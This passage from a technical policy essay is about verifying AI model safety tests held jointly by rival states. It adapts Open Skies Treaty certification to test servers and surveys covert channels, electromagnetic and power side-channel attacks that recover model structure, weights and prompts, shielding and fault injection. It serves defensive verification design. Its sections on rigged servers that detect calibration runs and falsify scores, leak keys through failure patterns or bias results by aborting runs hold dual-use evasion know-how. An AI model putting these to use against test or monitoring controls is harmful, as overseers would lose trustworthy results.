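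A rigged computer can leak information by failing. Cankaya notes that it can deliberately give a wrong answer, which stops the release of a result and so sends out one bit. It can send more by choosing which tests to spoil. If the states run 50 tests a year and tolerate up to three failures, there are 20,876 possible patterns of success and failure, enough to carry 14 bits. That is far too little for a 256-bit key, but enough to convey the answers to 14 yes-or-no questions about a military model. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such failures, and the owner state would want it to be very low.

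Requiring all three computers to agree also lets any party block a test through a fault in its own computer. The states could instead accept a result that any two computers agree on, but then one rival and the third party could together pass a false score. It would be safer to keep the rule, replace the suspect computer with another from the same party, and repeat the test.

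## Joint certification and escorts under the Open Skies Treaty

Before two states can choose servers by lot, they have to agree on which type of server to use and what it must be able to do. The Treaty on Open Skies has a detailed procedure for a similar problem. Its members may fly unarmed aircraft over each other's entire territory and take photographs, including of military bases. The member being photographed wants to be sure that a rival's cameras record no more than the treaty allows.

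The treaty dates from 1992 and took effect in 2002. In 2018 it had 34 members, including the United States and Russia, which have both since left.

### Limits on what a camera can see

The main text of the *Treaty On Open Skies* (Global Affairs Canada, 2002) limits each type of sensor by its ground resolution, the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground appear separate. The limit is 30 centimetres for photographic and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and 3 metres for imaging radar. All members must be able to buy the same sensors commercially, so a state that distrusts a sensor can study one at home.

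A camera records finer detail the lower it flies. If it can just separate objects 30 centimetres apart from a height of 3,000 metres, it can separate objects about 15 centimetres apart from 1,500 metres. Each camera therefore has a minimum height at which it stays within the treaty's resolution limit, and much of the certification consists of finding that height.

The certification annex of the *Treaty on Open Skies*, as reproduced on the Latvian legal website Likumi.lv, requires the state presenting an aircraft to give at least 60 days' notice. Every other member may ask to take part, normally with up to four people. Participants receive photographs and descriptions of each sensor two weeks in advance, then have up to three eight-hour periods to examine the aircraft on the ground. The presenting state must open panels for them if necessary, but participants may not damage or alter anything.

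Next, the aircraft flies over calibration targets, which for cameras are groups of black and white bars of different widths. The visitors may check the bars beforehand. Afterwards, the participants examine the film together, and the narrowest bar they can distinguish gives the camera's resolution. If they can't agree on the report, the aircraft may not fly missions until they do. States that stayed away can't object later. Only one aircraft of each type has to go through this process, provided the others carry identical sensors.

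### One mission, from notice to negatives

A mission in the observing state's own aircraft goes like this:

1. The observing state gives at least 72 hours' notice, and the observed state replies within 24 hours.
2. When the aircraft arrives, both sides check the covers over the sensor openings. The crew can't remove the covers from inside, so they can't take pictures on the way in.
3. Up to ten inspectors from the observed state have eight hours to compare the aircraft and its sensors with the certified ones and to look for forbidden equipment. They may use X-rays, ultrasound, a video probe and a data analyser. Both sides list the inspectors' tools beforehand, so the crew can make sure that nothing stays on board.
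4. The observed state may ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours over calibration targets. If a camera sees too much, the state can propose a greater minimum height or prohibit the mission.
5. The observing state presents its route at least 24 hours before take-off. The route may cover any point in the country. The observed state has four hours to accept it or propose changes, for example because of dangerous weather.
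6. Monitors from the observed state fly along, normally two plus one for each sensor control station, with an interpreter. They may walk around the aircraft, watch the sensors at work and listen to the radio. The crew may not transmit any images during the flight.
7. The crew seals the film in containers with both sides present. Whichever state develops it must let up to two officials from the other watch every step.
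8. The observing state keeps the original negative and the observed state can have a first-generation copy. If there are two originals, the observed state chooses first. Any other member can request copies too.
9. Both sides check the covers again and sign a report before the aircraft leaves.

The observed state can insist on supplying the aircraft. It then does not have to worry about hidden equipment, but the observing state may suspect that the cameras have been made to perform badly. The treaty therefore requires the observed state to provide sensors at the maximum permitted capability. The observing state may inspect them, request a demonstration flight and have its own people operate them. In warhead inspection terms, supplying the aircraft makes certification easier for the observed state and authentication harder for the observing state.

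An owner state that supplied the server for its own test would owe the examining state similar rights.

### The dispute over Russia's digital camera

In 2018 Russia presented the Tu-214ON for certification. The plane is a converted airliner with a digital camera that TASS identifies as the OSDCAM4060. Inspectors joined four demonstration flights in May, according to Shephard Media's *Russia begins Tu-214ON certification* (2018). In September, 72 experts from 23 states came to an airfield near Moscow for the final stage. A Russian official quoted in UAWire's *US disallows Russia to use new Tu-214 for Open Skies observation flights* claimed that 22 delegations were satisfied with the camera's resolution at all four operating heights.

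The American delegation refused to sign on 11 September and gave no reason. According to *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018), it was the only delegation to refuse, although the camera had won approval in 2016 for two other Russian aircraft. A week later Andrea Thompson, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told senators that the government "had to consult with some additional technical experts", but she did not say what about. The United States signed on 24 September, after a State Department official said that the aircraft and its sensor met all the treaty's requirements.

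It's hard to tell whether the objection was technical or political. The two states were already quarrelling over Russian limits on flights above Kaliningrad, Russia's enclave between Poland and Lithuania, and near the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The United States had restricted some Russian flights in response, and by September no member had flown a mission that year. But Defense News' *US, Russia remain at impasse over nuclear treaty flights* (2018) reports that Pentagon officials and members of Congress had worried since 2016 that Russia's digital sensors would collect more than American equipment could. In 2013 the United States had reportedly blocked an earlier Russian digital camera because it might record more than Russia admitted and because software might alter the pictures.

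Both suspicions are much harder to dispel for a digital camera than for film. A film camera's resolution depends on its lens, film and height, and inspectors can check all three. In a digital camera, software processes the picture before anybody sees it. The software could blur pictures to the legal limit when it detects the black and white bars and save sharper ones on real missions. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that similarly detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

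Patience and openness can overcome some of this distrust. Before an earlier certification of digital cameras, Russia carried out about 300 flight and ground tests over three years, shared the results with all members and invited 50 foreign experts to a preliminary round, according to a Russian official in Defense Mirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) dates the approval of digital equipment on Russia's An-30 aircraft to 2014. A paper from the research group BITS (2018) argues that joint crews and processing make the images highly authentic. These measures make it difficult to alter an image after the flight, but they can't expose a program that changed it inside the camera.

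The treaty requires a state that prohibits a flight to send all members a written explanation within seven days. The certification annex has no such rule for a state that refuses to sign the report. An agreement on AI tests should include one and require the refusing state to name the requirement that the server fails to meet.

### Why the two states left

President Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave because Russia was violating the treaty. The withdrawal took effect that November, after the six months' notice the treaty requires. Russia followed in 2021, complaining that the American exit had upset the treaty's balance and that the remaining members would not guarantee to keep their images from the United States. The War Zone's *Russia Looks To Repurpose Surveillance Jets After Open Skies Treaty Exit* reports that a Russian state company then offered the Tu-214ONs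 for other work.

Neither government gave a failed certification as its reason for leaving. The inspections could settle whether a camera met the rules, but they could not make Russia open Kaliningrad or keep the United States in the treaty. Russia's complaint about the images also shows why an AI agreement with more than two members would need a rule on whether a state that has left may still receive results from allies that remain.

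### Certifying a server and its test software

Suppose the two states want to certify a type of server for testing the 1-terabyte model with 5,000 secret questions. They could adapt the treaty's procedure as follows:

1. Sixty days ahead, both states receive a parts list, photographs of every circuit board, the firmware and the source code of the test software. Each buys a server of the same type to study at home.
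2. At the site, before any secrets arrive, experts from both states open the servers. They compare them with the photographs and with X-ray images, and read the firmware directly from the memory chips.
3. Each state compiles the test software itself and compares its fingerprint with that of the installed copy.
4. The experts try to make the server break the rules. They load a slightly altered program, leave out one state's signature, and request a longer answer than the agreement permits. The server has to refuse each time.
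5. The server tests a model whose results both states already know.
6. Both states sign a report with the serial numbers, the fingerprints and the known results.

The agreement would also need an equivalent of the 30-centimetre limit, so that a genuine result reveals no more than necessary. A grade from one to five, which carries a little over 2 bits, would reveal much less than a score from 0 to 5,000.

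Some of the treaty's rules are too lenient for servers. Three eight-hour periods are not enough to examine a machine with eight AI chips, and the ban on damage would prevent a laboratory from taking any chips apart. Under the treaty, one aircraft can represent its whole type, but an attacker needs to alter only one of the 100 servers, so the states should repeat at least the inspection, the fingerprint check and the known-model run on every server they use.

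### A known model in place of black and white bars

The known model could be one with public weights, so each state can run it on computers it trusts. Suppose both states ask it the same 1,000 public questions at home and it answers 612 correctly. The server at the site should then give the same 1,000 answers, with the software settings fixed so that the results repeat exactly. The states should compare every answer and not only the totals, because a faulty server could get a different 612 questions right.

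One model checks only one point on the scale. The treaty's targets have bars of several widths, and the states could likewise use several models, from one that clearly fails the safety test to one that clearly passes. They would want a few close to the pass mark, where a small error changes the verdict. They could make these by training copies of a public model on the tested skill for different lengths of time.

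A rigged server could detect a well-known public model and operate correctly until it receives a secret one. Two more calibration runs make this harder.

| Model | Questions | Who knows the right results beforehand | What the run can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Public | Both states | Ordinary faults and crude tampering |
| Public | Secret | The examining state | Changes to its questions or their grading |
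| Secret | Public | The owner state | Changes to its model |
| Secret | Secret | Nobody | This is the real test |

For the second run, the examining state puts its 5,000 questions to the public model at home and compares the results with the site's. The owner state does the same with its own model and the public questions. Both runs should happen in the same session as the real test so that the secrets don't spend extra days at the site.

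A careful attacker can still get past all three calibration runs. An owner state that has rigged the server can hide a signal in its model's weights, perhaps a pattern in a few of the trillion bytes, and have the server falsify the score only when that signal and unfamiliar questions appear together. The examining state could hide a signal in its questions in the same way. Tests with known models are therefore good at revealing faults and careless cheating, but the states still need to inspect the hardware or compare several computers.

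A known model also cannot expose a leak, because a server can answer every question correctly while sending out a decryption key by radio. The black and white bars that Open Skies inspectors use have the same limitation, which is why the inspectors also search the aircraft for extra equipment.

### When to certify again

Under the treaty, a state that wants to replace or add a sensor has to give 90 days' notice and have the new sensor certified before using it. If another member suspects that a certified sensor has changed, it can demand a demonstration flight. The two states could have similar rules for servers:

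| What happens | What the states do |
| --- | --- |
| The examining state writes new questions | Run the public model on them; no new certification |
| A technician fits an accepted spare part | Inspect it, record its serial number and repeat the known-model run |
| The test software or firmware changes | Review the change, compare fingerprints and repeat all calibration runs |
| The states want a new type of chip or server | Hold a full certification |
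| One state suspects a fault | Inspect the server and hold a demonstration run with both states present |
| Guards lose sight of an open server | Withdraw it until both states have examined it again |

Software makers publish updates much more often than air forces replace cameras. If new firmware came out every month and each version needed 60 days' notice, the certified version would always be out of date. Servers without an outside connection can do without most updates, so the states could freeze the software for a year and update it sooner only to fix a flaw that somebody could exploit at the site. But each state would then have a year to look for weaknesses in software it knows will not change.

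### What escorts may see

Open Skies monitors can watch the cameras at work because both states will receive the pictures anyway. Escorts at a test site would have that freedom only until the first secret material arrives. Before then, they could look into open servers, photograph circuit boards and read the test software on any screen.

Once the server holds decrypted weights or questions, the escorts should see only closed racks and intact seals. They can still watch each other, follow the agreed script and confirm that nobody approaches the machines alone, as under the two-person rule. No screen should show them a question, an answer or any part of the model. After the test, they see the result and a record of who approved each step.

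The treaty lets inspectors keep their notes without showing them to the other side. This would be harmless while the servers are empty, but during a test an inspector could copy down a 256-bit key in 64 characters. Notes taken during a test should therefore stay in the building. The treaty's inventory of tools needs no changes. Escorts could count every flashlight and camera that enters the room and check that each one leaves before any secrets are loaded onto the servers.

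Both states should also receive identical signed copies of the result, the software fingerprints and the approval record. They can't share the model's answers as Open Skies members share photographs, because the answers could reveal something about the model or the questions. If they later disagreed about a score, they would probably have to run the test again, whereas Open Skies members who disagree about a photograph can go back to their copies of the negative.

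## Leakage through radio waves, power draw and sound

A server can pass every certification test and still leak secrets while it runs, because computing gives off radio waves, heat and sound. Researchers have used such signals to recover the structure of neural networks, some of their weights and the gist of users' questions, though mainly from single chips and small boards. Joint custody makes this spying easier in one respect, because it puts each state's guards and instruments near machines that hold the other's secrets.

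### How a computation becomes a signal

A processor contains a huge number of tiny switches, and each draws a little current when it flips. The number that flip at once depends on the program and the data it handles, so the current varies with the work. The varying current produces a changing magnetic field and radio waves, and it can make parts of the circuit hum. Almost all of the power ends up as heat. These unintended signals, including the heat, are called emanations.

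Intelligence services knew before the public did that electronic equipment gives off signals that can reveal the data it handles. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), Wim van Eck showed in 1985 that someone outside a building could pick up a screen's radio waves and reconstruct the picture. In 2013 researchers worked out encryption keys from the sound of a computer using them. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) describes a systematic study that found two kinds of radio leakage from graphics chips (GPUs), which run most AI models. One is caused by changes in the chip's voltage and clock speed, and the other is a periodic signal at a fixed frequency.

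The textbook chapter *Side Channels* distinguishes side channels, which leak information by accident, from covert channels, which someone uses to leak it on purpose. Every working server has side channels, and a rigged one can also have covert channels. Covert channels are usually faster because the sender can choose a signal that is easy to receive.

### Structure, weights and words

A model's structure is the easiest thing to recover. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) held a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a desktop graphics card's power cable. They used software to infer the type, order and size of an unknown network's layers from a single run. The inferred sequence of layers was exactly right for 40 of 64 test networks. The signal depended on the kind of operation, not the numbers involved, so it did not reveal the weights.

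Maia and colleagues' software worked best when trained on the same type of card as the target, but a different unit of that type was good enough. Two states that each buy a certified server to study at home would have such a unit. *Energon* (2025) looks at what a graphics chip's power use and heat reveal about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

Recovering weights takes much more effort. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, after removing their metal coolers. They recorded the emanations while the network processed known inputs, then tried every plausible value for a weight and kept the one that best predicted the recordings. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports that the attack on the Nano took about 15 million recordings over ten days. Nvidia acknowledged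 the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

After the recording, calculating each one-byte weight took about five minutes. At that speed, one computer would need 9.5 million years for the 1-terabyte model's trillion weights, and a million computers would need nine and a half years. A model that differs from a public one in only a few places is easier to recover. If the owner state had changed 10 million weights, a thousand computers could recover them in about five weeks, assuming the attack worked as well on a large machine.

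Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, needed far fewer recordings, typically a few hundred thousand or fewer per weight. They recovered all 288 weights in one layer of a tiny network on a Jetson, this time from the specialized circuits that large models use. They also put an antenna near an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card running a language model with about a billion weights. The antenna still picked up the card's emissions from 100 centimetres away, through glass. Statistical tests showed that the radio signal depended on the weights and the inputs, but this falls far short of reading out a whole model. The team calls this part of the work exploratory.

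The examining state's questions can leak as well. In October 2026, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, by Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, reported an attack on a language model of the same size running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer the size of a credit card. Using a probe at the circuit board, the attack correctly identified, 97 per cent of the time, which of 50 sensitive words the model was producing. For words not recorded in advance, the right one was among the top 100 of about 128,000 candidates in 67 per cent of cases. The attack could also reconstruct the general meaning of the prompt.

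The test conditions made the attack easier. The team fixed the processor's speed, limited the model's answers to two words, and lined up the recordings using a timing signal from the computer, which a real attacker would not have.

| Experiment | Target | Position of the sensor | What it recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maia and colleagues | Single desktop graphics cards | Millimetres from the power cable | The network's structure |
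| BarraCUDA | Two small Jetson computers | On the board, cooler removed | Individual weights |
| Kraken, close up | One small Jetson computer | At the chip | All 288 weights of one layer |
| Kraken, at a distance | One desktop graphics card | 25 to 100 centimetres away | Signs that the signal depends on weights and inputs |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | One Raspberry Pi | At the circuit board | Words of the answer, gist of the prompt |

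None of these experiments attacked a full server rack. The Jetson Nano's graphics chip has 128 processing cores and the Orin Nano's has 1,024, while an Nvidia H100 has more than 14,000. The hypothetical test would run on at least 13 H100s, each with a different part of the model, and their signals would overlap. That makes an attack harder, but a state could spend years practising on an identical rack with much better instruments than these experiments used.

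### Why joint custody brings the listeners closer

Each state already has some of the information it needs for these attacks. Extracting weights requires knowing the model's inputs, and the examining state knows them because it wrote the questions. Alhalawani and colleagues could reconstruct prompts because the model's weights were public, and an owner state could try the same with its own model because it knows the weights.

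Joint custody also gives each state the time near the machine that it needs to make a recording. If the owner state hosted the test alone, the examining state's people would never get close enough to record the model. At a shared site, the examining state's guards may stand a metre from the racks for days, and its cameras and sensors may stay for years. The owner's guards have the same opportunity to record the test questions.

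An attacker's equipment doesn't have to be close to its target if the two share a power supply. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra found in *Information Leakage through Physical Layer Supply Voltage Coupling Vulnerability* (2024) that variations caused by one circuit's data spread through the supply voltage to other circuits on the same chip or board, where an attacker can read them without modifying the target. Mohammad Islam, Shaolei Ren and their co-authors have shown that one tenant of a shared data centre can estimate its neighbours' power use from small ripples in the common supply or from the noise of their fans. *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* (2020) used sound from a server room to sort the servers' power use into four levels.

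Total power use doesn't reveal individual weights, but it could reveal the test result. In Alhalawani and colleagues' recordings, the model produces one long burst of activity while it processes the prompt, then a shorter one for each word or part of a word in its answer. A meter on the building's supply would record much less detail. But if the model refuses dangerous requests in one sentence and answers the others at length, the host could still estimate how many of the 5,000 questions it refused. The agreed software can prevent this by making every answer take the same time, though this makes the test longer.

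### How long each secret would take to leak

Even a covert channel that carries 1 bit a second would leak the 256-bit decryption key in just over four minutes, and researchers have built much faster ones. The table shows how long the invented test's three secrets would take to leak at some of the rates MIRI collected: the key, 5 megabytes of questions and 1 terabyte of weights.

| Covert channel | Bits per second | Key | Questions | Weights |
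| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnetic field, 1.5 metres away, through a metal cage | 40 | 6 seconds | 12 days | 6,300 years |
| Power line, using only software on the sending computer | 1,000 | 0.3 seconds | 11 hours | 254 years |
| Radio waves from ordinary memory, through 15 centimetres of concrete | 100,000 | 3 milliseconds | 7 minutes | 2.5 years |
| Hidden ultrasound transmitter, through 6 centimetres of steel | 17 million | 15 microseconds | 2 seconds | 5 days |

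At 1 megabit a second, the weights would take 93 days to leak. Stealing a whole model this way therefore requires either a fast channel, probably with hidden transmitters, or a long time. Any of these channels could leak the questions during a long test, or a key almost immediately. A simple fact about the model's design, such as its number of layers, takes only a few bits.

The owner state can make the key less useful to a thief. It could cut the weights into a million 1-megabyte pieces and encrypt each with its own random key. The keys would add up to 32 megabytes, which would take about eight years to leak at 1 bit a second and three days at 1 kilobit a second. The owner would have to bring the keys by hand, because if it sent them encrypted over a line, a thief who had recorded the transmission would need only the one short key that encrypted it.

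### Walls, noise and filters

MIRI surveyed these channels because an owner might use radio or sound to get data past network taps like those in Cankaya's auditing design and in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). MIRI considers a leak of a few kilobits a second tolerable in that case, because that rate is of little use for running a secret AI project. An evaluation room needs a far stricter limit, as Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also notes.

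The difference is easy to calculate. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which any channel can carry information:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B the width of the frequency band in hertz, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. If a rigged server can use a band of 1 gigahertz, its signal must be at least 62 decibels weaker than the noise to limit the leak to 1 kilobit a second, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten. The signal must be about 142 decibels weaker than the noise for a 256-bit key to take a year to leak. The evaluation room therefore needs 80 decibels, or a factor of a hundred million, more protection than MIRI's data centre. Real transmitters fall short of the theoretical maximum, so this is a cautious estimate.

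A metal enclosure provides most of the protection against leakage by radio. At the frequencies of memory chips, a millimetre of steel blocks almost all radio signals, and the leaks come from doors, vents, pipes and cables. MIRI proposes running the vents, pipes and cables through metal ducts with at least two right-angled bends. It reports that some enclosures built to a US intelligence standard weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, but those enclosures don't have to let in the cooling air and heavy cables that an AI rack needs.

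Slow magnetic fields pass through such walls, as the first row of the table shows. MIRI leaves them out because they carry so little data, but they can leak a key in six seconds, so an evaluation room needs protection against them. Distance is the best remedy. The magnetic field of a small source falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so moving a sensor from 1.5 to 15 metres away makes the field a thousand times weaker, a loss of 60 decibels. The same move weakens ordinary radio waves by only 20 decibels. The two states could put the enclosure in the middle of an empty hall and keep everybody well back while the machines hold secrets.

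Noise can mask signals that leak through the walls. MIRI suggests putting a jammer inside the enclosure, where the metal also keeps the noise from interfering with radios outside. But anyone who knows the noise pattern can subtract it, and MIRI's design relies on this to let the inspectors' sensors work despite their own jamming. In an evaluation room, a jammer supplied by the examining state would therefore hide nothing from that state. Each state should bring its own jammer and keep the pattern secret, but then neither state's sensors could pick up signals through the other's noise.

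The software can also disguise the weights, a method called masking. Before each multiplication, it splits a weight *w* into a random number *r* and the remainder *w − r*, multiplies each part by the input and adds the results. The total is the same, but neither part alone reveals the weight. This at least doubles the number of multiplications, which a site with 100 servers could handle. Attackers can sometimes defeat masking by combining the signals from both parts, and Horvath and colleagues used a related technique in *Kraken* to speed up their attack. Processing many inputs at once also makes the signals harder to read, but it didn't stop either of their attacks. In *BarraCUDA*, recording and aligning the data took five days with 16 inputs at a time and two days with single inputs.

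Leaks through power cables are harder to block, because the electricity has to get through. Filters remove high frequencies but must pass the mains frequency of 50 or 60 hertz, and commercial models typically pass frequencies up to several thousand hertz. If the signal in a 10-kilohertz band is as strong as the noise, one cable can carry 10 kilobits a second. MIRI counts 64 power cables in a unit of eight racks, which could together carry 640 kilobits a second. It thinks added noise could reduce this to tens of bits a second per cable, which is still too much for a room that holds cryptographic keys.

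A small test could run on batteries instead of mains power. The two servers that would hold the 1-terabyte model together draw about 20 kilowatts, so five hours of testing would take 100 kilowatt-hours, about the capacity of a large electric car's battery. The states could put the batteries inside the enclosure, charge them while the machines are empty, and unplug the power cable before either state releases a key. Cooling would require more batteries.

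Metal panels stop nearly all ultrasound in air, but steel frames and pipes carry it well, so MIRI recommends leaving air gaps between the racks and standing them on vibration-damping feet. It also recommends letting the cooling water fall through the air into a transparent tank, which interrupts sound and any electrical signal in the water and would reveal a hidden cable.

MIRI estimates the materials for its version at $35,000 to $150,000 per eight-rack unit, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. The filters are probably the largest expense, and the estimate excludes the guards. A stricter enclosure for one evaluation room would cost more, but the states would need only one per site.

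### Limits on what people carry

The cheapest protection is a strict search at the door. A phone contains a microphone, a magnetic compass and several radios, and a device no bigger than a coin can record for days. Guards should therefore leave all their own battery-powered devices outside, including watches and headphones, and use radios and torches that both states have inspected. The states need to agree on substitutes for hearing aids and pacemakers, or require the wearers to stay outside the hall.

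Searches are also the best way to find covert transmitters. An AI server has no need for an ultrasonic transmitter, and one that sends through air has to be exposed to the air, so an inspector has a fair chance of seeing it. A search is less likely to find a transmitter built into a chip, so the site has to rely on the walls and noise to guard against that.

### Sensors that may only raise an alarm

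To detect a covert transmitter, the states could install radio receivers, microphones and magnetic sensors in the room. But any sensor that can detect a leak can also record it. The radio tamper detector that Staat and colleagues tested has its antennas inside the server's case, much closer than the antenna in *Kraken*. If the examining state supplied such a detector, that state would have a receiver right next to the owner's model.

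In Cankaya's draft, such sensors send their owner only an alarm, and both states check that the sensors behave as specified. Even an alarm can carry information if the sensor can vary its timing. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one alarm timed to the second can carry 16 bits. If the sensors report to the outside only once a day, with "alarm" or "no alarm", they can send at most 1 bit a day, and sending a 256-bit key would take more than eight months. Inside the room, the alarm can still make the servers erase their keys immediately.

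MIRI suggests deterring the owner of a data centre by keeping the sensors' true sensitivity secret. Two states that inspect each other's instruments can't keep that secret, so they would need sensors that work even when the rival knows exactly what they can detect.

### One line out of the room

The score has to leave through a cable, which could also leak other information. The arrangement with three computers already includes one safeguard, a retransmitter that the owner state uses to convert the light in the cable into electricity and back. This protects the owner's secrets from the examining state, but it doesn't protect the questions, because the owner's computer could hide the questions in the light for the owner's retransmitter to read and pass on.

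With a retransmitter from each state, one behind the other and both inside the enclosure, neither could do this:

1. The owner's retransmitter receives the score and sends it on as fresh light. Anything that the examining state's computer has hidden in the original light is gone.
2. The examining state's retransmitter does the same. If the owner's device has added a hidden message about the questions, it stops here.
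3. Glass splitters send copies of the final signal back to both states' computers, which check that the score is still the one they calculated.
4. The score leaves at a time the states have fixed beforehand. If it could leave at any second within an hour, its timing could carry almost 12 bits.

The links that carry the return copies in step 3 must be one-way so that data can't leak out through them. Cankaya's draft describes such a link, built with an optical isolator that lets light through in only one direction. Only the sending end has a laser and only the receiving end has a light detector, so the receiving end can't send a signal back. A splitter on the line lets the other state check that no light travels the wrong way.

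The questions and the weights could enter the room over similar links, but both would have to be encrypted, because the watching state would see everything that passes through the splitters. If that state recorded the encrypted weights and the key leaked, it could decrypt them. It would be safer to carry the questions and the weights in on disks before the door closes. The only data cable through the wall would then be the one that carries the score.

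## Faults caused through power, cooling and maintenance

The host usually supplies a shielded test room's electricity and cooling, so it can disturb a test without anyone entering the room. The best-known fault attacks on enclaves needed control of the server itself, so the greater danger from outside is a well-timed interruption. Such an interruption can bias a score, carry a message or delay a test, and it looks like an accident.

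### What the host can do from outside

Electricity normally reaches the servers through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that takes over if the mains fail. *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (2025) describes how it then flows through distribution units to the racks and the cooling equipment. A host that runs these systems can lower the voltage, switch the power off and on, warm the cooling water, or shut down the power or cooling completely.

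Fault injection means deliberately causing errors in a computation by disturbing its physical conditions. A lower voltage makes a chip's circuits slower, and if a result isn't ready in time, the chip carries on with a wrong value. *Faults That Fortify* (2026), a study of graphics chips at reduced voltage, gives the approximate chance of such a fault:

P ≈ e<sup>−β(V − V<sub>min</sub>)</sup>

V is the supply voltage, V<sub>min</sub> is the lowest voltage at which the chip is stable, and β is a constant that depends on the chip. Halving the margin between V and V<sub>min</sub> raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of an error to one in a million. A slightly low voltage mostly causes small arithmetic errors, while a very low one makes the chip's results unstable.

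A host who controls the mains supply can't directly set the voltage at the chip. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong et al., 2026) describes a chain of converters and energy stores between the grid and the chip. Converters are designed to keep their output steady, so a small dip in the mains probably never reaches the chip, and a large one switches the server off. An overheated server usually slows down and then shuts down. The host can therefore cause a shutdown much more reliably than a wrong answer.

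Surges and heat also wear out parts. If five of the 100 servers fail in a normal year and the host ruins one more each month, the guards have to supervise 17 repairs a year instead of five. Each repair gives a technician access to a rack.

### What fault attacks on processors have achieved

Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020), in *VoltPillager*, recovered secret keys from software running in Intel enclaves. They had to open the computer and connect a device, which cost about $30, to the main circuit board. They tested personal computers, not servers. The processor's temperature affected how often the faults succeeded and whether the computer kept running, so a host that controls the cooling could help an accomplice who had put a device inside.

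Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, attacked three generations of AMD's Epyc server processors through the security processor, a small separate core that manages the enclave's keys. They made this core run their own software, which lets an attacker decrypt an enclave's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack required attaching wires to the server's circuit board and several hours of preparation, after which it took between 13.5 and 46.5 minutes on average, depending on the processor.

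The attack restarts the server repeatedly until it succeeds, so guards might notice that the server is taking unusually long to start. An attacker could work unnoticed on another processor in its own laboratory, but that processor wouldn't be on the site's list.

Two members of the VoltPillager team, Chen and Oswald (2023), later found a way to cause faults without touching the server. In *PMFault*, they used administrator rights on a Supermicro server to take control of the small management computer on its main circuit board, and through it caused faults in an Intel enclave. In another experiment, they destroyed a Xeon server processor by raising its voltage to nearly twice the rated maximum. Supermicro told them the attacks don't work on its next generation of boards.

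A host outside the guarded room has no wires on the circuit board and no administrator account, but it might get into the management computer if the servers' management network runs to a control room elsewhere in the building. The states should therefore end the management cables inside the guarded zone or leave them unplugged. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) notes that remote fault injection is typically less precise than methods that use equipment at the chip, but destroying a processor doesn't require much precision.

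### A better score by stopping bad runs

Anyone who can cut the power to an AI evaluation can bias its result. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so its score varies from run to run, and someone who can stop the bad runs can keep doing so until a good one comes up. Security researchers often assume that a power cut can't falsify anything. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a proposal for checking where a protected cloud computer is running, ignores attacks that merely stop the service because they "may prevent availability but do not affect integrity". Ignoring them is reasonable for a task with one right answer, but not for an evaluation whose score varies between runs.

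Suppose the model passes 40 per cent of the questions on average, and the owner state wants a higher score. If the answers vary independently, keeping the best of ten complete runs raises the score on average by at most

1.54 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / n)

where n is the number of questions. The factor 1.54 is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the best of ten runs and a typical one. With 5,000 questions the gain is about 1.1 percentage points, and with 200 questions it is 5.3. A real model answers many questions the same way every time, which makes the gain smaller. If four-fifths of the answers never changed, the gain on 5,000 questions would be about 0.5 points. But if one software setting makes many answers change together, the gain could be larger.

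Even picking the best of 100 runs would add only about 1.7 points to the score on 5,000 questions, so a large set of questions is good protection unless the model is very close to the pass mark. The cheat also needs to know how a run is going before stopping it. The host might be able to tell from the servers' power draw, or a rigged server could track the grades and crash when they are bad.

Random arithmetic errors could also falsify a score, because they usually make a capable model perform worse. In a test of dangerous skills, this would help a state that wants its own model to look harmless. The state wouldn't have to control which answers go wrong, but it would probably need an accomplice or a rigged part inside the server to lower the voltage by the right amount.

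### Failures that carry a message

A rigged server that can choose which questions to fail can leak far more than one that can only spoil whole tests. Suppose a test has 5,000 questions, the agreement permits ten failures per test, the server repeats each failed question, and somebody outside can tell when each failure happens. There are C(5000, 10), or about 2.7 × 10<sup>30</sup>, ways to place the ten failures, so the pattern can carry about 101 bits. Three such tests could leak a 256-bit key that the owner state had reused, and a single test could leak it if 30 failures were allowed.

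The states can prevent most of this by concealing the timing of the failures. The software repeats each failed question inside the room and reports only the total at the end. A total from zero to ten carries about 3.5 bits. The host might still see pauses on its electricity meter, so the servers should draw steady power or run on batteries.

The host could also use the cooling system to send a message to a rigged server in the room. Servers measure their own temperature, so slightly warmer water could signal that the calibration runs are over and the real test has begun.

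### Outages that delay a test

Some outages will be genuine. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia chips. Between January 2022 and May 2024, Delta's operators announced eight system-wide outages. Network problems caused three, file systems two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply one. The servers with AI chips were available 99.5 per cent of the time, and one chip error put a server out of action for 23 hours.

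A short outage could delay testing for far longer than the outage itself, because it might have hidden a break-in. The servers would erase their keys, the guards would check every seal, and the owner state would have to deliver its key again. If these steps took two days, a host could delay a test by ten days with five one-second power cuts.

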